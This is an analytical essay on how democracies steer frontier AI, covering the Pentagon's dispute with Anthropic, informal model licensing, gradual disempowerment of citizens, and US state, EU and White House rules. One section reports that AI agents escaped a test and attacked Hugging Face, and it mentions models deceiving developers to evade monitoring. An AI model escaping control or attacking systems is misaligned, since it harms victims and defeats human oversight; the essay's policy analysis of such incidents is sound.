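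The appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the sense of the 2018 act, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but considered them irrelevant. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had found this unconvincing because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

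Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked, even if those terms were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith. National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to any software company that can update its product or cut off customers who don't pay.

The ruling left Anthropic free to sell to other parts of the federal government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major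 cases since 2018.

By the standards for democratic steering, the Pentagon could certainly enforce its decision, and one court confirmed its authority, but its record on answering to citizens is mixed. Judge Lin overruled the decision within a month, though the courts had to decide whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether the United States should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could settle the question of use by law, but Hegseth sent its committees letters about a decision he had already made, without describing any milder measures he had considered.

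The dispute also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little, because a government that needs only one willing supplier can usually find one. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

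### The June withdrawal and the unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration would have needed authority from an existing or new law to create a licensing system.

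The export-control order came ten days later and kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. According to RANE, the company was acting under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become normal procedure.

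The government had a plausible reason to act quickly, since the most advanced models could let attackers automate campaigns against thousands of computer systems at once and Congress might take years to pass a law. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action against Fable to security fears. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. But Transformer's commentator suspected that officials were less worried about the model than they claimed and were continuing their feud with the company. The pressure on OpenAI, which had its own agreement with the Pentagon, suggests that security was at least part of the reason.

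The administration reportedly completed its framework for testing new models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in early November officials were still refusing to release details. An October analysis in Lawfare also called the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers now need the government's permission in practice, though no law requires it.

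The administration met most of the conditions for steering. It had early access to new models, changed what two leading companies released, and reversed its decision about Fable within three weeks. Export law gave it at least a claim to authority over Anthropic's models. But it did not tell citizens which models the framework covered or what a model had to do to pass, so they could not judge whether officials applied it fairly. Axios' *AI+ Government* called these case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

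Informal pressure is also harder to challenge in court than a formal order. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, the government had to produce its reasons, which filled only four pages. OpenAI agreed to a request, which left no decision for a judge to review. A developer has good reason to agree to such requests if the same administration can exclude it from military contracts or block its exports.

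The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a government that approves models before release could demand concessions in return, including control over what the models can say. The accounts of the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases contain no evidence that the administration did this, but if it does in future, a secret framework will make the demand hard to discover. Officials could publish the criteria, the reasons for each decision and the appeals procedure while keeping the technical details of possible cyberattacks confidential.

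## Why governments listen to citizens, and whether automation removes the reason

A president who can replace soldiers with AI needs fewer accomplices for a coup. Even a government that never breaks the law might behave differently if it didn't need most of its citizens. Citizen leverage is the pressure that ordinary people can put on rulers and companies by refusing to work, pay, fight or vote for them. If AI weakens that pressure enough, a government may have little reason to do what voters want, about AI or anything else.

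The argument has four premises:

1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI can replace most people in these roles.
3. A government that needs its citizens less will respond to them less.
4. Votes and courts cannot make up the difference for long.

The conclusion is that governments will become less responsive even if elections continue. That would simultaneously weaken every plan to steer AI through elected bodies, however well legislators had written the rules.

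### Two versions of the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broader case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a social system aligned if it mostly gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
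3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread between systems. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to influence its future, or even to feed itself.

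Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a state that ran without people. Governments educate their citizens partly because productive citizens pay more tax. They cannot treat the population too badly, because their soldiers and police officers come from it. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. AI could take over all of this work, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they begin.

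Nobody has to plan such a change. One ministry may automate to save money and another to keep up with a rival country, and each decision could look sensible by itself.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states, companies and other large organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI earns the money instead, a government gets no financial return from building schools. Drago and Laine compare this with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its citizens' work. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in citizens more than oil does, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to extract and guard it.

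The two works disagree about who would end up in control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the owners of AI and the governments that tax them do very well, at least for a while, and everyone else becomes irrelevant. Kulveit and colleagues think ministers and company directors could lose control too, because they would rely on AI systems whose advice they could no longer check.

Their remedies differ as well. Drago and Laine want to decentralise AI, and their proposals resemble those Leicht surveys. They also recommend better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI in the name of safety. They think making institutions more democratic would help, but that institutions alone "won't be stable" once the incentives have changed. Kulveit and colleagues are more willing to restrict AI, for example by limiting what it may own or what it may decide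 without a person, but they see such limits mostly as a way to gain time. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the outcome they describe.

### A model of concessions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a well-known theory of why elites give up power in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001). A much simpler model keeps their central idea that rulers concede when refusal would cost them more. If citizens will strike with probability *p* when the government refuses a demand, and a strike would destroy *L* units of output, then

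largest concession = *p* × *L*

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 depend on labour, and the chance of a general strike is 0.3. The government will concede up to 0.3 × 60 = 18 units to prevent one. If automation leaves only 10 units dependent on labour, the government will concede at most 3, even though citizens are just as angry and as likely to strike.

Elections can increase what a government will concede. Suppose that refusal also adds 0.4 to the government's probability of losing the next election, and that staying in office is worth 50 units to it. The largest concession it would make then rises by 20 units. But if the government can suppress both threats, it will not concede more than it would lose by suppressing them.

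| What the government faces | 60 units depend on labour | 10 units depend on labour |
|---|---|---|
| A possible strike | 18 | 3 |
| A possible strike and election defeat | 38 | 23 |
| The same, but it can suppress both for 5 units | 5 | 5 |

With these invented numbers, automation reduces the largest concession by 83% if citizens can only strike and by 39% if they can also vote. Easy suppression weakens citizens' leverage more than either figure shows, because it makes elections as harmless to the government as strikes.

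The model leaves out several important things, including the difference between output that labour produces and output that depends on labour. Suppose the only remaining workers are technicians who keep the power stations running, and the economy would lose 70 units if they stopped. With a 0.3 chance of that strike, the expected loss would be 21 units, more than the expected loss from a general strike before automation. Partial automation could therefore give a few essential workers and their unions more leverage while everyone else loses it.

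The model also represents a concession as a single payment. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the ruling class cannot commit to sharing income in the future, which Leventoglu (2014) identifies as the main reason regimes change in their model. Workers who can threaten a revolt this year may be unable to do so next year, so a promise of future payments is worth little to them. The right to vote is worth more because they can use it to defend their share later. Citizens who expect to lose leverage should therefore try to turn it into lasting legal powers while they still have it. It is much less clear whether those powers would survive once the leverage that won them is gone.

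Leventoglu extends the theory by adding a middle class whose support any revolution or coup needs to succeed. The simple model has only two sides, so it cannot describe a government that buys off one group to ignore another. The chance of a strike is also fixed in the model, although workers may be less willing to strike if a machine can replace them the next day. The model also leaves out governments that grant a demand because they think it is right.

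### Whether governments respond because they need people

Military history gives some support to the idea that people gain influence when their rulers need them. Drago and Laine take the example of ancient metalworking from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. More recently, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war it had fought with millions of ordinary soldiers.

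But the Soviet Union also needed its workers and conscripts, and it denied them free elections for about 70 years. Citizens gain little from being needed if the police can stop them from striking.

For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on who took part in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006, to see which groups succeed when they do act together. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers or the urban middle classes dominated a movement than when other groups did, or when there was no organised mass opposition. The result for industrial workers remained very robust after they accounted for other explanations, but the evidence for the middle classes was mixed.

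Peasants, by contrast, rarely achieved democratic reforms, according to the same researchers' article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They also compare two Arab Spring uprisings. Tunisia's movement included organised labour and led to a peaceful democratic transition. Middle-class professionals dominated Egypt's movement, and democracy there soon failed. But Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021, and the unions that had helped to create the country's democracy could not protect it.

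Other research also links democratisation to workers, though not to workers alone. Jacobin's *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (2019) summarises a study that attributes the democratic progress of the past 150 years to class struggle. In *Intellectuals and Democratization*, Kurzman and Leahey examined the countries that became either more or less democratic between 1989 and 1996. Measures of the working class and the middle class predicted democratisation, as did the proportion of adults with higher education. Educated people might keep some influence after AI had taken their jobs, as long as governments still paid for universities.

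None of this research shows exactly why industrial workers did so well. They could stop production, but they also had unions, worked close together and lived in cities. If organisation was what mattered, people without jobs might find another way to organise. The research is also about how countries become democratic, and keeping a democracy may require much less leverage than creating one. Manufacturing provided about three in ten American jobs in the early 1950s and now provides fewer than one in ten, yet the United States still holds competitive elections. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those workers found other jobs and kept paying taxes.

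Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic in assuming that states are already fairly well aligned with what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy once the analysis accounted for wealthy people and organised interest groups. If that is right, Americans lost much of their influence while employers still needed them, and the institutions meant to prevent further losses may already be too weak.

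Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got the policy they wanted only slightly more than half the time. The government may therefore often do what the middle class wants, even if Gilens and Page could not separate the influence of the middle class from that of the rich. Kulveit and colleagues say they do not consider today's systems just or fully satisfactory. Their argument requires only that governments now respond to citizens to some degree, and that AI could reduce this responsiveness.

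But it matters whether citizens would notice the reduction. In an international survey, 28% of American adults scored at the lowest levels of literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. People who struggle with long texts may still judge a government well, but they may find it harder to follow a slow change in how it makes decisions. This objection makes the paper's conclusion more worrying, because a country that starts with weaker institutions has less time to act.

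### Whether AI will replace enough workers

Wages and other payments for work have made up around 60% of the US economy for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Machines took over a great deal of work during that time, but people moved to tasks that machines could not do. The leverage argument holds only if this pattern ends. Kulveit and colleagues think it could, because AI may eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, including any new ones people would otherwise move to.

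Automation may never replace all human workers. Robots are less advanced than software, some laws require a human decision, and customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher. Drago and Laine accept that unions, regulation and cautious managers could slow automation, and they expect physical work to last longer than office work. They argue that parents will still want human teachers, but governments will have no financial reason to pay for schools. This is persuasive if governments fund schools mainly to get productive taxpayers, and less so if they do it because parents vote.

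Automation could also start to hurt workers long before it fully replaces them. In a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that both works cite, wages rise at first but collapse before AI can do every task. In another of their scenarios, automation slows after an initial surge, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The path of wages depends on how many tasks remain for people and how quickly AI takes over the rest.

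Drago and Laine expect companies to start by hiring fewer junior office workers, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. AI would then take over more senior jobs as it improved. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found early signs of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), which used data from the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

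Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. Chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Both results can be true, because a company can stop recruiting without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could reliably finish a day's programming work, so they are weak evidence of how many people today's models could replace.

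Another sign to watch is where governments get their revenue. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies ever supplied as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would depend much less on their citizens' earnings. In 2022, taxes on all companies combined were still far below that level in the average OECD country.

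### What oil states reveal

No government can yet fund itself from AI revenue, but several can do so from oil. If rulers are less responsive when they don't depend on taxpayers, oil-rich countries should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and estimated how fuel exports affected the score five years later, after accounting for income, religion, OECD membership and earlier score. A rise of one standard deviation in fuel exports as a share of the economy lowered the score by about half a point. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

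The effect was much larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovered an oil field worth $10 billion a year, the model predicted a loss of 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Consistent with the leverage argument, exports of food and other farm products, which take many more workers to produce, did not make countries less democratic.

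Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and including those taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Higher government spending and larger military budgets explained a little more. Taxation therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but most of the effect remained after including it. Ross's measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so it cannot show whether a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would behave like an oil state.

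Ross notes in a footnote to the paper that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious weakness, because oil-rich countries might have been less democratic for some other reason, such as a weak state that failed to develop other industries.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo investigated that possibility in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and estimated how each might have developed without its resources. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil, gas and minerals. Many of the tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

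*Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) finds that oil's effect on democracy varied greatly between regions. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, those of the Middle East have remained dictatorships, and Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed results. Smith and Waldner conclude that if oil does harm democracy, it does so almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there the evidence may be misleading, because several small monarchies might not exist as separate states without their oil. Similar territories without oil became part of larger countries, so they do not appear in the data. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic.

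Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) answered the sceptics in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* by examining 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was also spreading elsewhere for much of this period, so the comparison with other oil producers is more informative. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the average trend in the sample, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests became more common and elections more competitive.

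Andersen and colleagues also offer an explanation for why long historical studies find no harm. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil. Most exporting governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves, and the association between oil and dictatorship appears mainly after that. But their method is limited because some other event could have coincided with the decline in production. The countries also remained much less democratic than those that had never produced oil.

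*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) concludes that petroleum makes existing dictatorships last longer. The evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships is weaker. If it does, Guyana, a democracy that recently became a large oil producer, should be a likely case, but *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that the risks to its democracy did not come from oil.

The comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI, because an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. It may also overstate the danger, because AI profits go first to private companies, not to the treasury, and private ownership apparently limited the political harm from oil before nationalisation. But a government that has to tax AI companies might become more responsive to them than to voters, much as Lindblom described. The private oil owners were foreign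 companies that could not vote or easily lobby in the producing country, and domestic AI companies might have far more influence.

### Norway and Oman

Norway is the best-known objection to the idea that a government will stop listening to its citizens if it needs their money less. It has been one of the world's largest oil exporters for decades and is still a stable democracy with good public services. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

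Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a well-functioning democracy, an honest civil service and an independent press when it discovered oil. They cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly democratic ones did not. Drago and Laine concede a good deal here, since most of the countries where companies now develop frontier AI were democracies before they had it. They answer that few countries are governed as well as Norway and that democracy has been declining worldwide for almost two decades.

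A stronger reply is that Norway has always depended on its workers. Roughly 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its schools, hospitals, factories and army all need people. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a large income from a resource without becoming a dictatorship, but not what would happen if most Norwegians' work were no longer needed.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both dictatorships, each under a single ruler since the 1970s, and each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

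*The Intelligence Curse* takes this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion early in his reign, which gave him good reason to spend money on his subjects. Rulers may therefore provide for people whose work they do not need, as long as those people can threaten them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, because a government with advanced AI could detect a rebellion early and defeat it with autonomous weapons. Even in Oman, the sultan shared his wealth but did not give his subjects the power to remove him, so they could not steer anything in the sense defined here.

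### Whether votes and courts are enough

Votes do not depend on what a voter earns. Pensioners do little paid work, pay less income tax than they used to and do not serve in the army, but politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Courts also protect people who have no economic power. A judge can order a government to pay a disabled person's benefits without asking what that person contributes to the economy.

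This is the most important objection to the leverage argument, because elections could give people enough influence even if AI did all the work. But pensioners are an imperfect example because they live alongside younger people who still work, want their parents to be secure and expect to retire themselves. A government that abandoned pensioners would anger workers too. If nobody worked, pensioners would have no such allies with economic power.

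Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might continue to win office by votes but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would still choose who held office but have less influence over what the state did. Governments could also remove rights gradually, because each step would harm them less than it does now. Elections and courts depend on people to count votes and carry out judges' orders, but a government that controlled automated police might not need the cooperation of people who objected.

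The reply is convincing about the distant future, but it does not show that the decline would be automatic. Voters can insist that humans run elections and command the police, and a parliament can ban the surveillance that would make protest ineffective, but they would have to do this while ministers still feared losing an election. The most worrying row in the concession model for them is the one where suppression costs only five units, and a legislature can raise that cost by law.

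Making citizens richer would not help them decide what companies build. If AI makes a country ten times richer, its government could give every citizen a comfortable life at very little cost, and some people expect it to do so even without pressure. But that government might still ignore citizens when they objected to a dangerous model. Drago and Laine also argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power.

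Large payments could even make citizens weaker. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government normally depends on its taxpayers, whereas people who live on state payments depend on the government. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone, voters would lose their economic leverage over ministers just as ministers gained leverage over them. The same risk applies to funds that pay citizens from AI profits if politicians can decide who receives the money. The risk is smaller where the law gives everyone the same payment and a court will enforce it, but citizens' income would still depend on the government obeying the court.

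## What legislatures, regulators and elections have achieved

Presidents and ministers risk losing elections, so voters can still push them to regulate frontier AI. Several legislatures have passed laws about it since 2024. These laws steer AI only if they change what companies build or release, and the American ones mostly require companies to disclose information.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

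California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they impose most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They mainly address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or escape their developer's or user's control.

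A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for these risks and what it does about them. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, though it may leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details. State officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. This matters because the leading developers have not released their strongest models.

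Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws in detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
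| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which largely requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

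California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). For example, a company that promises not to release models that can design a virus can be fined for releasing such a model. But the company writes the framework and can later change it, and the maximum fine is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large.

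SB 53 has affected what companies publish. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But the leading developers had already published similar policies voluntarily, and it is hard to find a model that any of them delayed or redesigned because of the law.

Disclosure could still lead to steering later. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a response to a problem much like Collingridge's: early rules may be bad ones that are hard to change, while late rules leave people exposed. The law is supposed to give officials the evidence to write better rules. (One contributor to the study has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

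### The Hugging Face attack

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not lead to a report on the first major incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may count, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm (California Assembly, 2025). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, which may also have excluded the attack.

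The Medicare portal breach hurt nobody, so it probably would not have qualified either. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference in such a case, because the state's definition is almost the same.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Investigators can ask for much more than a standard incident report contains, but they first have to know that an incident occurred.

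California may strengthen its rules. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include continuous oversight of developers and emergency measures (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The plan would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). SB 53 does not include this power, and the legislature has not yet enacted it.

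California has already gone further with companion chatbots, which simulate friendship and other relationships. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law's default settings limit children to an hour at a time and two hours a day with a companion chatbot, and only a parent can change these limits, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Once the law takes effect, companies that serve children in California will have to redesign their products. This is steering in the full sense, although it applies to a product built on AI models and not to the models themselves.

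### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that takes precedence over them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea.

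President Trump then sought much the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In 2026 the administration also asked Congress to pre-empt state rules on AI development. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as likely targets.

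An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the administration would have to convince a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Trump's order did not stop New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which passed SB 315 the following summer.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that differing state laws favour large companies, which can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong 2026, in *Transcript*). This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but much weaker for these three, which use the same compute and revenue thresholds and exempt a start-up with $20 million in revenue from most of their duties.

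OpenAI makes a different argument for pre-emption. It wants Congress to adopt the core of the three state laws, add a federal testing centre and then override state rules on the same risks. This would extend protections to the other 47 states, but it would prevent any state from going further if Congress stopped updating the law. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so companies already have good reason to apply those states' rules nationally.

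Support for local control often depends on which level of government would have it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI laws, but the state's SB 53 prevents cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later. Developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that use it in their products, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

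The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model and order its developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so if one breaks the rules, the Commission would usually stop it after release.

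The fines are also much larger than those in the American states, at up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, so it is too early to judge them by fines or withdrawals. Some companies changed their behaviour before enforcement began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a detailed code of practice in 2025, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had earlier withheld some models from Europe in response to regulation, though European legislators presumably wanted companies to make their products safer rather than withhold them.

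Other parts of the act have run late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal left the main duties for frontier developers in place, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Most developers will probably have replaced those models by then.

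The EU also faces pressure from Washington. Kratsios told Congress that the administration was trying to protect American companies from foreign rules it considered stifling. European voters have more power over the Commission than over decisions made in California, though that power is indirect. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and the EU's courts can overturn its decisions.

### The White House Accord

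On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An external auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

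The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign his "super intelligence" accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

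| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the audit itself, so a company could meet all these deadlines before its auditor had examined any models. The accord also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

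Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A company can abandon such a pledge simply by announcing it, and the next president may not object. A statute applies to every company that meets its definition, including those that did not want to sign the accord, and a court can enforce it whatever the current president thinks. Repealing it takes another vote of the legislature.

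Pledges take effect sooner, however. The companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing, while Illinois's first compulsory audits begin in 2028. The administration can also pressure a company that breaks its word, because its informal control over model releases amounts to de facto licensing. That could make the accord more effective, but companies would be answering to the president rather than to a law that voters could read.

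States might be able to make parts of the accord binding. If a developer wrote its promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them.

### Culpepper on public attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation for why laws about business are often mild. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examines how several countries, including France, Germany and Japan, regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters paid attention, and managers usually got the rules they wanted because they knew more about the subject than politicians did, had skilled lobbyists and often helped write the rules in informal committees. Executive pay attracted far more attention, and managers had less influence over it because politicians could win votes by opposing them.

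The state laws on frontier AI fit the first half of this argument. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators dropped the requirement. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

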